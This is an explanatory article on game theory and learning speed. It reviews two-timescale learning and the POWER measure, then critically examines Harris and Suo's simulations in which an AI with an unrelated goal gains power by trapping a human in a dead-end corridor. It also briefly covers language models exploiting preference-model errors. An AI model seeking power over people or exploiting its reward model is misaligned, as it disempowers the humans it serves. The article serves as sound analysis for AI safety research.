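# Power between a human and an AI opponent that learns far faster

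## Games, learning and what it means to learn faster

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo began a series of simulations by asking whether AIs that learn faster than humans would compete with them by default. The title of the series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, refers to the hypothesis that intelligent systems tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying alive and gathering resources, whatever their final goals are. In their model, the human finishes learning before the AI arrives and never adapts to it. Under that assumption, the two tended to compete for power even when their goals were unrelated.

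The question belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to the study of how players improve at such choices through experience. Both fields have exact definitions for words that are vague in the question. "Faster" might mean moving quickly or improving quickly, and "compete" might mean fighting over a single prize or clashing when both sides could gain.

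### The vocabulary of games

A game has players, a set of possible actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), two suspects in a robbery each confess or keep quiet, and each suspect's payoff is the number of years they spend free out of the next seven. If both keep quiet, they get six years each, and if both confess, they get one each. If only one confesses, that suspect gets all seven and the other gets none.

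A policy is a rule for what a player does in each situation. "Keep quiet at first, then copy whatever the other suspect did last time" is a policy for suspects who face the same choice repeatedly. In a game played only once, a policy is a single action or a set of odds over actions.

A player's best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent policy. Confessing is the best response both to silence (seven years of freedom instead of six) and to a confession (one year instead of none). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Here, the equilibrium is for both suspects to confess, although each would prefer that both stay silent.

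In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The usual example is matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players can gain or lose together, like two friends who want to meet at the same stadium gate and don't care which one. Harris and Suo ask whether competition arises by default, which would be a pointless question in a zero-sum game because competition is there from the start. Their finding is of interest because they gave the human and the AI unrelated goals rather than opposed ones.

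All of this assumes that the players choose at the same time. If one player chooses first, expecting the other to give its best response, the first is the leader and the second is the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader makes its best choice given how the follower will respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that lends based on credit scores and applicants who take out extra credit cards to raise their scores. If the bank leads, its equilibrium choice is the lending rule that works best for it once applicants have adapted to the rule. Whether leading is an advantage depends on the game.

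None of these definitions includes learning. Osborne and Rubinstein say explicitly that Nash equilibrium is a static notion that does not explain how players might reach it. *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, an online text, assumes that every player has already learned what the others will do by playing often enough.

While players are still learning, the equilibrium can be a poor guide. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which two people each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more gives $5 to the other. Undercutting the other player by a dollar always pays above $180, so the only equilibrium is for both to name $180. Yet of some 21,000 students on game theory courses, 22 percent chose $180 and 43 percent chose $300. Learning probably doesn't explain all of this, since people may dislike taking a few dollars from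 a stranger. Still, a player who had studied the students' choices would name $298, the best response to them, while one who had studied only the theory would name $180 and never collect more than $185.

### Learning speed and its look-alikes

Learning speed is how quickly a player improves its policy in response to what the other player does, and it is meaningful only relative to the other player's speed. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, spammers who rewrite their messages once a week learn quickly compared with a filter that stays in place for months, but slowly compared with one whose owner retrains it every couple of hours.

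Speed of acting is the quality that people most easily mistake for it. A shop program that reprices its goods every second by an unchanging formula acts very fast and learns nothing. A cleaner case comes from Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, who had people and AI models play a two-player version of the card game *The Mind*. The pair must lay down all their cards, numbered 1 to 100, in ascending order without communicating, so the only signal is how long each player waits. The simplest of the programmed partners waited half a second for every point between the last card on the table and its own lowest card. That figure is its tempo, and it governs how fast the partner plays. Some partners kept the tempo for the whole game. Others corrected it after every card, moving it 30 percent of the way toward the pace they had just observed,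 so that a card played at one second per point would shift the tempo from 0.5 to 0.65. A partner with a fixed tempo of a tenth of a second would play five times as fast as the original and never adjust at all. (The two qualities do have a causal link: a player who gets through more rounds in an hour has more to learn from.)

The same experiment separates learning from depth of reasoning about the opponent. Yang and colleagues also built partners that treat silence as evidence. The longer the other player waits, the more likely it is that their lowest card is high, and the partner plays once it is 85 percent sure that its own card is lower. With the tempo correction switched off, such a partner updates its beliefs about the hidden cards throughout a round, but its policy is the same at the tenth level as at the first. A simple partner with the correction switched on adapts to the human's pace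 without reasoning about what the human holds.

Strength of play once learning is over is also different from speed of learning. A fixed chess engine can beat almost anyone without learning anything during a match, while a gifted beginner may lose every game but improve with each one. Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this difference. Frontier models matched or outdid people at playing cards in order, but none of the models tested seemed to adapt efficiently to its partner during the game, whereas the people did. The game involved cooperating with programmed partners, so the result is only weak evidence about a contest between a human and an AI.

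A pricing model that involves no data shows the same separation. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) consider two firms that let algorithms set their prices. Each algorithm keeps shifting toward whatever currently raises its own firm's profit, at a learning rate the firm chose in advance. The two rates determine how prices move and how long they take to settle, but every pair of positive rates leads to the same low, competitive price.

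That model represents patience, the weight a player puts on later payoffs, with a separate number, the discount rate. In one class of markets, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that more patient firms choose slower learning algorithms. In their numerical example, a firm gains 1 by undercutting a rival whose price is high and 2 by matching a rival whose price is already low. An algorithm that moves quickly to the low price therefore strengthens the rival algorithm's incentive to follow, and the profitable period of high prices ends sooner for both firms. With a discount rate of 1, the firms settle on a learning rate of about 0.48. The chosen rate is proportional to the discount rate, so firms that discounted the future half as heavily would settle on about 0.24. In markets where undercutting gains a firm more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, each firm always wants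 to learn faster.

Measuring learning speed requires tracking how performance changes, rather than taking a single score, and it matters which change is tracked. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) counted how many rounds groups needed to solve a coordination task in each of five successive games. When the feedback told groups only the direction of their error, human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game. For language models, the change ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds to 0.31 more, and none of these figures was clearly different from zero. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead measured how many rounds a player took to recover after an opponent switched strategy. AI players recovered faster, in 3.7 rounds compared with 5.4 for people. Steady improvement and recovery from a sudden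 change may well be different abilities. The recovery figures also call for some caution, because the same table lists recovery times against opponents with a fixed strategy, who presumably never switch.

### An illustration: the quantity game

Suppose that a human and an AI sell the same good. The human brings *h* units to market and the AI brings *a* units, each unit sells for 12 − *h* − *a*, and production costs nothing. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Economists call the general form Cournot's game, after the economist who published it in 1838. Osborne (2002) solves it in *An introduction to game theory* for any level of demand and any constant unit cost.

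The human's profit is quantity times price:

*h* × (12 − *h* − *a*)

If the AI's quantity *a* is fixed, the human earns nothing by selling either 0 units or 12 − *a* units, since the price drops to zero at 12 − *a*. Profit rises and falls symmetrically between those points, so it peaks halfway. The human's best response is therefore (12 − *a*)/2, and by the same argument the AI's is (12 − *h*)/2. For example, the human should sell 5 units if the AI sells 2, and 3 units if the AI sells 6.

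In a Nash equilibrium both conditions hold at once. Substituting the AI's best response into the human's gives *h* = 3 + *h*/4, so *h* = 4 and *a* = 4. The price is 4 and each player earns 16. A player who switched to 3 or 5 units while the other stayed at 4 would earn 15.

The game is general-sum. If each player sold 3 units, the price would be 6 and both would earn 18. This arrangement is unstable because the best response to 3 is 4.5, which would earn the player who switched 20.25 and leave the other with 13.5. Osborne points out that the same structure describes people who share a resource, such as farmers on a village green, where each extra sheep makes the grazing worse for everyone and the farmers end up keeping too many.

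Learning matters when a player has to find its best response by trial. Suppose the human sells 4 units every round and the AI starts from zero, closing a fixed fraction of the gap to its best response each round. An AI that closes half the gap sells 2 units, then 3, then 3.5. One that closes a tenth of it sells 0.4, then 0.76, then about 1.08. Both AIs act once per round and approach 4 units and a profit of 16, so they differ only in learning speed.

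### What "balance of power" can mean

The plainest meaning is who earns more. In the Nash equilibrium of the quantity game the answer is nobody, at 16 each.

Power can also mean determining the outcome. Each extra unit the human sells lowers the AI's best response by half a unit, and vice versa, so the players are again equal by this measure as long as they choose simultaneously. The measure is harder to apply when one player can decide who goes first. Zrnic and colleagues show that an online platform can choose whether it leads or follows its users by choosing how often it updates its model. In one standard prediction problem, both sides do better when the users lead. A platform that lets them lead gains by giving up the first move, and it is not obvious which side determined the result.

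In the sense closest to Harris and Suo's work, the player who keeps more options has more power. Harris describes an agent as powerful if, before its goal is settled, it could easily achieve many different goals. An agent in the middle square of a three-by-three grid has more power than one in a corner, because it can reach any square in at most two steps, while the agent in the corner may need four. A player can lose every alternative without earning less. For example, if a contract required the human to sell exactly 4 units and the AI also sold 4, the human would have no other choice but would still earn a profit of 16.

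Giving up options can strengthen a player's position. A reader of Harris's first post imagined a used car that could change hands at any price between $5,000 and $10,000. The buyer publicly commits to pay no more than $5,000, and the seller can verify the commitment. The buyer now has fewer options, but the seller's best move is to accept $5,000. Harris replied that whether such a sacrifice helps depends on the context, and that something similar had happened in the simulations. An agent could trap the other one in a dead-end corridor, but only by standing at the entrance and giving up its own freedom to move. The agent valued being able to do this but still preferred to keep its own options open.

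## Why a large gap in learning speed makes a game easier to analyse

A player who learns alone has a fixed target. If the AI in the quantity game never changes its output, the human's profit plotted against the human's own output is a curve with a single peak, and a human who keeps adjusting output in the direction that raises profit will reach it. Once the AI learns too, the curve shifts after every round, so the peak may have moved by the time the human gets there. Proofs that a lone learner finds its best policy no longer apply, because they assume that the problem stays the same.

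Agents that adjust at the same time can fail to settle on a good strategy even when they all want the same thing. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan et al., 2023) describes three agents that each receive a noisy reading of a hidden number. Each agent multiplies its reading by a weight and reports the result, and the team's estimate is the average of the three reports. If two agents use a weight of zero, the third does best with a weight of 2, which is high because averaging divides its report by three. But if all three start at zero and adjust at once, they all jump to 2 and the team overshoots. The best response to two partners at 2 is −2/3, so all three switch to that, and then to about 2.9. Each switch leaves them a third further from the best common weight, 6/7, so they never reach it.

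If the agents take turns, their weights do settle at 6/7. While one agent adjusts, the others stay frozen, so it has a fixed target again. In any game with a shared and bounded score, a turn never lowers the score, so the score must eventually level off (though possibly at a point that the agents could improve on only by changing together). The drawback is that only one agent learns at a time. Nekoei and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which one agent learns at a high rate while the others learn at a low one, and the agents take turns as the fast learner. On 12 cooperative tasks, including simulated warehouses and StarCraft battles, this beat both equal learning rates and strict turn-taking in most cases.

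If the same player always learns much faster than the other, the game has timescale separation, meaning that the faster player finishes adapting before the slower one has noticeably changed.

### One game on two clocks

Suppose that both players in the quantity game learn by gradient steps. In each round, a player works out how much its profit would rise per extra unit if the other player's quantity stayed the same, and then changes its own quantity in proportion. This rate of change is a partial derivative. For the human it is 12 − 2*h* − *a*, and for the AI it is 12 − *h* − 2*a*. The two update rules are:

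new *h* = *h* + *α* × (12 − 2*h* − *a*)

new *a* = *a* + *β* × (12 − *h* − 2*a*)

The step sizes *α* and *β* are the players' learning rates. Suppose *α* is 0.001 and *β* is 0.1, and the human starts at 2 units and the AI at zero. The AI's best response to 2 units is 5, and in each round the AI closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After 20 rounds it sells about 4.9 units, while the human has moved by less than a tenth of a unit. The human's quantity is therefore almost constant while the AI adjusts. The human takes hundreds of rounds to change by one unit, and throughout that change the AI has almost finished responding.

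*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) makes this exact by letting the ratio *α*/*β* shrink to zero as learning goes on. In one of its simulations, the slow player's step size in round *k* is 1/*k* and the fast player's is 1/*k*^(2/3). The ratio is then 1/*k*^(1/3), which is a tenth after a thousand rounds and a hundredth after a million. Each player's step sizes add up to infinity, so the shrinking steps don't stop either player before it gets where it is heading. Their squares have a finite sum, which lets random errors in the players' estimates average out.

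The proof measures time first in the AI's steps and then in the human's. On the AI's time scale, the human's movement per unit of time shrinks to zero. The AI therefore behaves as though the human's quantity, *h*, were constant, and it converges to its best response, *r*(*h*), which depends only on *h*. On the human's time scale, the AI's quantity stays so close to *r*(*h*) that *r*(*h*) can replace it, which leaves an equation in *h* alone.

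If the human, as leader, chooses with the AI's response in mind, the game becomes two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other, and neither changes while it is being solved. The inner problem is to find the AI's best quantity, *r*(*h*), for each value of *h*. The outer problem is to find the *h* that is best for the human, given that the AI always responds with *r*(*h*).

Borkar developed the two-timescale method in 1997, before it was applied to learning in games. It was a version of stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that improve an estimate step by step from noisy data. Fiez and colleagues take their convergence results from that theory. They also adapt a later bound by Borkar and Pattathil to a finite number of rounds. Under the adapted bound, once the players are close to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower will very probably stay within a small distance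 of its best response from some round onwards. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) also traces the idea to the engineering theory of systems in which some parts react much faster than others. The designer of a learning algorithm usually chooses the gap in speed, whereas in an electrical circuit the materials may fix it.

### Three kinds of slow player

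Timescale separation settles what the fast player does, but the slow player could still behave in several ways.

A human whose policy is fixed, as in Harris and Suo's simulations, no longer learns, so *α* is zero. The AI moves to its best response and stays there, so the outcome depends entirely on the human's policy. A human who always sells 2 units earns 10, while the AI sells 5 and earns 25. A human who always sells 4 units earns as much as the AI.

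A myopic human learns but ignores the AI's response. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) defines a myopic player as one who in effect believes that it cannot influence what its opponent will do later. The update rule for *h* above describes such a human because it holds the AI's quantity fixed.

An anticipating human also learns slowly, but counts the AI's response as part of the effect of each change. The half-unit cut that the AI makes for each extra unit from the human raises the price by a half on all *h* units, so the anticipating human adds *h*/2 to the myopic calculation:

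new *h* = *h* + *α* × (12 − 2*h* − *a* + *h*/2)

The expression in brackets is now the total derivative of the human's profit, which combines the direct effect of selling more with the indirect effect through the AI's response. Fiez and colleagues use this rule for their leader.

It is tempting to think that the slower learner becomes the leader automatically, since the faster one is always responding to it. The quantity game shows that this is wrong. When both players are myopic, learning can come to rest only where neither quantity changes:

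*α* × (12 − 2*h* − *a*) = 0

*β* × (12 − *h* − 2*a*) = 0

The learning rates cancel out as long as both are above zero, so the solution is *h* = 4 and *a* = 4, the Nash equilibrium, whether the AI learns at the same rate as the human or a million times faster. An anticipating human paired with the same AI settles at 6 units because the equation for *h* has an extra term.

The learning rates affect how the players reach their final quantities. If both start at zero and learn equally fast, their quantities rise together. If the AI learns much faster, it climbs to nearly 6 units before the human sells much, and earns about 36 a round. The human then slowly sells more and the AI sells less, until both sell 4. In this case, learning faster gives the AI a long and profitable head start, but no lasting advantage over a human who keeps learning.

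A resting point also has to attract the players, or they will drift away after any small disturbance. Chasnov and colleagues work out when this happens if each action is a single number. Their test uses a table that shows how each player's update responds to a small change in either player's action. For the quantity game, its rows are (−2*α*, −*α*) and (−*β*, −2*β*). If the players take small enough steps, the point attracts them from nearby when the diagonal entries have a negative sum and the determinant is positive. Here the sum is −2(*α* + *β*) and the determinant is 3*αβ*, so both conditions hold at any positive rates.

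The same reasoning applies to every stable Nash equilibrium in games of this type. Changing the learning rates multiplies each row of the matrix by a positive number, which cannot change the sign of the determinant or of either diagonal entry. When actions consist of several numbers, such as quantities of several goods, changing the learning rates can make a stable equilibrium unstable, or an unstable one stable. Learning speed can then affect which resting point the players reach, but it still cannot create a new one.

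Fiez and colleagues ran a version of the quantity game with different numbers. Under plain gradient learning, the two firms settled at the Nash quantities, 30.67 and 33.67. Under the leader-follower procedure, they settled at the Stackelberg quantities, 46 and 26. In that procedure, the leader both learned more slowly than the follower and used the total derivative. The cancellation above implies that the total derivative, rather than the slower rate, moved the resting point. The slower rate keeps the follower close to its best response, which makes the leader's calculation accurate.

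Zero-sum games are an exception. When the AI is at its best response, a very small change in its action doesn't affect its own payoff, so in a zero-sum game it doesn't affect the human's payoff either. The indirect effect that an anticipating human takes into account is therefore zero. Fiez and Ratliff use this fact to show that the partial and total derivatives vanish at the same points, so slow learning by a myopic player can be enough to reach a leader's outcome. In the quantity game, an extra unit from an AI at its best response barely changes the AI's payoff but lowers the price of everything the human sells. A result about slow leaders in zero-sum games therefore doesn't carry over to a human and an AI whose interests only partly conflict.

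### Conditions, and how they fail

The nested version of the game is well defined only if the AI has a single best response to each human policy, and the leader's gradient calculation also requires that response to change smoothly. Both conditions fail in the quantity game if the AI must pay a fee of 4 per round to sell anything. When the human sells 8 units, the AI breaks even whether it sells 2 units at a price of 2 or leaves the market, but the human earns 16 if the AI stays and 32 if it leaves. The AI strictly prefers to stay if the human sells slightly less than 8 units, and to leave if the human sells slightly more. Its best response *r*(*h*) therefore jumps at 8 units, where it has no slope for the anticipating human to use.

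In the altered game, a fast learner can also miss its best response altogether. If the human sells 9 units, the AI should leave. But an AI that adjusts in small steps will settle at 1.5 units and lose 1.75 per round, because selling slightly less makes the loss worse. Fiez and colleagues partly allow for this. They characterise the follower's response by local conditions, and some of their results hold only if the players start near the equilibrium. A model that gives the AI the true best response assumes both that the AI learns fast and that its search doesn't get stuck, and no amount of extra time guarantees the latter.

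The fast player's learning also has to settle when the slow player holds still. Suppose that in the original game the human stays at 2 units and the AI uses a step size of 1. Starting from zero, the AI jumps to 10, then back to zero, then to 10 again, and never gets any closer to 5. The human therefore never faces an opponent that has finished responding, however large the ratio of step sizes is. The analysis depends on how soon the fast player settles, and beyond a certain point larger steps delay settling or prevent it.

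The slow player may not settle even if the fast one does. Fiez and colleagues warn that learning can end in a repeating cycle or, outside zero-sum games, settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, even though the leader in their model anticipates the follower.

The cleanest theorems assume that the ratio of fast to slow learning grows without limit, which is not true of any real pair of learners. Fiez and Ratliff have the most complete answer for finite ratios, but only for zero-sum games. Earlier work had covered equal rates, where learning can settle at points that are not equilibria of any kind, and infinite ratios, where this cannot happen. Fiez and Ratliff prove that each strict local minmax point (the zero-sum, local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium) has a finite threshold ratio above which it attracts nearby players, and that any other resting point becomes unstable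 once the ratio is high enough.

The threshold can be low. In one example, each player controls two numbers and the game has a single equilibrium. The players move away from it when they learn at equal rates, but it attracts them whenever the fast player learns more than twice as quickly as the slow one. This is encouraging for using the simplified model on real learners, but the guarantee applies only to players who are already close to the equilibrium. The threshold also varies from point to point, and calculating it requires knowing the shape of the payoffs there. Someone who knew only that an AI learned ten times faster than a person could not tell whether that gap exceeded the threshold.

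### Separation by design

Engineers who build both players can choose the gap in learning speed. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this inside a single AI agent that learns by trial and error. One of the agent's networks, the encoder, turns raw observations into a compact description. The other uses that description to estimate how much reward each action will bring. When the two train together, each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other. Martinez and colleagues make the estimating network a slow leader and the encoder a fast follower, with the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's going to zero. They report that agents trained this way need less experience to learn and perform better at the end.

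Their leader is myopic, however, because Martinez and colleagues leave out the indirect part of the total derivative, which takes too much computation for large networks. They rely on the difference in learning rates instead. In the version that worked best, the leader minimises the average squared error of its estimates and the follower minimises the variance of the errors. Because these aims differ, the missing term may not be zero, and training may not end at a Stackelberg equilibrium. The benefit may well come from giving each network a steadier target rather than from leadership in the strict sense.

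A more recent example comes from training language models on human preferences. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two responses a person would choose, and then train a language model to produce responses that the preference model favours. If the preference model makes mistakes, the language model can learn to exploit them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) looks for such mistakes with a zero-sum game between two language models. The leader writes a response to a prompt. The follower reads it and writes an alternative, and five preference models judge which is better. The leader tries to keep the five in agreement, while the follower tries to make them disagree. Comparisons on which they disagree are good candidates to show to people.

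Formenti and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the game converges to a unique equilibrium under a very mild condition. Both players are penalised for straying from their original policies, and each has an effective step, which is its learning rate multiplied by the strength of its penalty. The follower's effective step only has to be larger than the leader's, by any margin, and no greater than 1. The penalties make the equilibrium unique. It also helps that the follower reads the leader's response before writing its own, because its best reply to a given response then doesn't depend on the leader's policy, and only the leader's best policy changes as the other player learns.

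When Formenti and colleagues trained real language models, however, the process was highly sensitive to the two learning rates and often became unstable. They therefore started with equal rates and gradually raised the follower's relative to the leader's. On new prompts, the preference models disagreed and were wrong on average in 9.6 percent of the trained pair's comparisons, compared with 4.4 percent of the untrained pair's. The untrained pair produced more wrong answers overall (34.3 percent of comparisons against 19.4), but fewer that disagreement would have flagged. Another language model, not people, decided which answers were wrong.

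Formenti and colleagues also trained a follower against a leader that never changed. This follower did worse than the one whose leader kept learning on all four overall measures of a standard instruction-following test. They suggest that a follower with a fixed opponent can succeed by exploiting that opponent's quirks, without learning to write useful responses. If this is right, some of a fast learner's success against a fixed human might also come from exploiting habits that the human would drop if the model allowed it.

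## A model of human and AI power in which the human stops learning

In Harris and Suo's simulations, the AI faces a human whose habits never change. The simulations measure how much reward each agent could expect from every position, averaged over the many goals the agent might have, rather than how often the AI wins. This measure comes from earlier work on agents that are alone in their environment.

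### POWER for a single agent

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a quantity called POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states, such as the squares of a grid, and receives a reward for each step it spends in a state. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives the reward for each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1, *γ*, sets how far ahead the agent looks, because each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by *γ*.

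To calculate the POWER of a state *s*, one draws a reward function at random, works out the most that the agent could earn by starting from *s*, and averages the answer over many draws:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards, so if every state had a reward of 1, POWER would be 1 at any discount factor. The next reward has nine tenths of the weight when *γ* is 0.1, but only a hundredth when *γ* is 0.99.

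Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it always receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues also give a case in between, in which the agent can visit a second state but has to step back out each time. The agent's POWER in that case is about 0.61 when *γ* is 0.5. With *n* states to settle in, all one step away, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra option adds less than the last.

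Turner and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most reward functions. The proof pairs each reward function that gives more POWER to the state with fewer options with one that gives more to the other state, by swapping the rewards of matching states. The state with fewer options therefore cannot have more POWER under a majority of reward functions. Related arguments show that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, to avoid shutdown. Here "most" means most of the ways to assign the same rewards to different states, regardless of which goals a developer is likely to give an AI.

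POWER sometimes differs from what people ordinarily mean by power. A reader of Harris's first post pointed out that babies would have more power than adults, because every decision closes off alternatives, and Harris agreed. The same reader asked about an AI that was very good at making paperclips and very bad at everything else. Most people would call it powerful, but it would score poorly on an average over all goals. Harris answered that such an AI would first gather POWER, since makers of thumbtacks and safety pins need the same resources, and would then use all of it to make paperclips.

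An agent's POWER also depends on how far ahead it plans. In a maze, Harris found that a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Two far-sighted agents might well want the same cells, but simulations of one agent cannot show whether they would fight over them. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand whether seeking POWER disempowers others.

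### Adding a second agent

With two agents, the most that one can earn depends on the other's policy, and two agents at their best responses may have several equilibria that give different answers. Harris and Suo get round this by having the agents learn one after the other:

1. Draw two reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI. The draw can make them identical, unrelated or something in between.
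2. Train the human to the best policy in a world where the AI chooses among its available moves at random.
3. Fix the human's policy.
4. Train the AI to its best response to that policy.
5. Let the two policies play each other from every possible starting state and work out what each agent earns. Repeat for many draws and take the average.

The random AI in step 2 represents an AI that nobody has built yet. Its components exist, but they aren't working towards anything, and the human treats them as part of nature.

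The order of training is based on an analogy with evolution. Humans learn much faster than evolution works, so to a person nature seems to stand still. Harris and Suo expect powerful AIs, whose computations run at electronic speed or faster, to learn so much faster than people that to an AI the person will seem to stand still. This is the limiting case of timescale separation. The analogy's weak point is that people, unlike evolution, can see their faster opponent coming and prepare for it. A model that puts people in evolution's place leaves out this advantage from the start.

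Each agent then has its own version of POWER:

POWERₕ(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*ₕ(*s* | *π*ₕ, *π*ₐ) − *R*ₕ(*s*)]

POWERₐ(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*ₐ(*s* | *π*ₐ, *π*ₕ) − *R*ₐ(*s*)]

The state *s* now includes both agents' positions, and E averages over pairs of reward functions. When the human follows the fixed policy *π*ₕ and the AI follows its trained policy *π*ₐ, *V*ₕ is what the human earns and *V*ₐ is what the AI earns.

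*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) prints the human's formula with the AI's reward subtracted instead of the human's own. This looks like a slip, since the paper's detailed derivation has the version above. It would not change the paper's numbers, because both agents' rewards average 1/2 in every state, but it would matter if the averages differed.

The two formulas have the same form but measure different things. The AI's policy is the best one available against this human, so POWERₐ still describes what the AI could achieve. The human's policy was the best one before the AI changed the world, so POWERₕ describes only what that policy achieves now. It leaves out what the human could gain by changing policy, even if the gain would be large. Harris and Suo acknowledge that this loosens the original definition, which considered only optimal policies.

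### An illustration: three rooms

A made-up example shows how much the fixed policy can matter. Suppose a human can enter any one of three rooms and then stays there for good. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and she knows all three. On her own, she picks the best room, whose reward averages 0.75. Because she never leaves the room, this is also her POWER at the start.

An AI then arrives and, for reasons of its own, closes one room at random. A human who can relearn picks the better of the two open rooms and averages 0.67. A human with a fixed policy still goes to her favourite room. Two times out of three it is open, and she averages 0.75. Otherwise she stays at the closed door for good and gets 0, which brings her overall average to 0.5.

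The fixed human loses 0.25 in total when the AI arrives. The adaptable human loses only 0.08, from having one room fewer. The fixed human loses the same 0.08 for that reason, and another 0.17, or two thirds of her total loss, because she cannot try another door. With ten rooms, that share would rise to nine tenths, because an adaptable human loses little from having one room fewer out of ten. Harris and Suo's procedure has no equivalent of the human who relearns, so their figures do not separate the two parts of the loss.

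### Instrumental misalignment by default

The first two-agent simulations take place on a three-by-three grid. The agents move at the same time and may stand on the same square, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Harris and Suo calculate each agent's POWER in every joint state, then the correlation between the two agents' POWER across those states. A correlation of 1 means that one agent's POWER increases linearly with the other's, and a negative correlation means that states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

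They compare this with the correlation between the agents' goals. Suppose a human and an AI are building a house together. Their goals correlate to the extent that they want the same finished house, while their POWER correlates to the extent that the same stages of the work are useful to both. For example, if both want a swimming pool, they will both value a large hole in the garden.

When the goals are identical, the POWER correlation is exactly 1 because the two agents always receive the same reward at the same moment. The human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and she is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914). Harris and Suo interpret this as trust in a more capable partner. The human's fixed policy probably also contributes, since freedom of movement is more useful to the agent that can adapt.

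When the goals are unrelated, the POWER correlation is about −0.5. The human has most POWER when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and less when the AI is more central. Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment by default" for this pattern, in which agents with statistically unrelated goals value states in opposed ways. They infer that two such agents will, on average, compete.

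They then mix the two cases to find out how similar the goals must be for the opposition to disappear. The POWER correlation reaches zero when the correlation between the goals is about 0.2. Below that, the agents remain misaligned even though their goals partly agree.

The later simulations use only unrelated goals and a maze of 31 cells, which has 961 joint states. Harris and Suo vary the planning horizon and add a rule that the agents may not occupy the same cell, so each can now block the other.

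| POWER correlation in the maze | Short horizon (*γ* = 0.1) | Long horizon (*γ* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, but physical contact changes them in opposite directions. Short-sighted agents become less opposed because neither benefits from standing next to the other. In one joint state, the AI stands in a corridor cell right beside the human, and the new rule cuts her POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. In another, the AI is at a junction farther away, and her POWER barely changes (0.653 to 0.651). The AI also has less POWER when the two are adjacent.

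Far-sighted agents become more opposed because of the dead-end corridor in which the AI can trap the human. Harris and Suo found that the AI's POWER peaks when the human is in one of two corridor cells and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit. The human's POWER is much lower in those cells than elsewhere. The effect appeared fairly abruptly as they raised *γ* past about 0.9, which surprised them.

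Trapping the human can help an AI with an unrelated goal because its rewards depend on both their positions. If she can't leave, the AI can presumably reach a good combination of positions more easily and stay there. The human's training makes her easier to trap. She learned to move in a maze where the AI wandered at random, so an AI standing in the exit would soon have wandered off. Waiting for it to move was sensible then, but against the trained AI it resembles standing at the closed door in the three-room example.

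### From a correlation to a contest

When the agents can share a cell, neither can block the other, but one can still lose from the other's freedom because of how Harris and Suo draw the rewards. Every joint state gets its own reward, so what the human earns in the centre of the grid depends on where the AI is standing. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that each time the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own square, neither could affect the other without contact, and the POWER correlation over all 81 joint states would be exactly zero. Agents with "unrelated goals" in this model still care a great deal about each other's positions, but for unrelated reasons.

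Rewards of this kind can produce a negative correlation without any real competition. Suppose that both agents look only one step ahead and the human can choose between two squares. If the AI cannot move, she picks the better of two rewards and averages 0.67, while the AI averages 0.5. If the AI also has two squares to choose from, each of the human's squares could give her either of two rewards, depending on what the AI does. Her best choice is then the square with the higher average reward, and she averages about 0.62. The AI now averages 0.67, so its extra option has raised its POWER and lowered hers.

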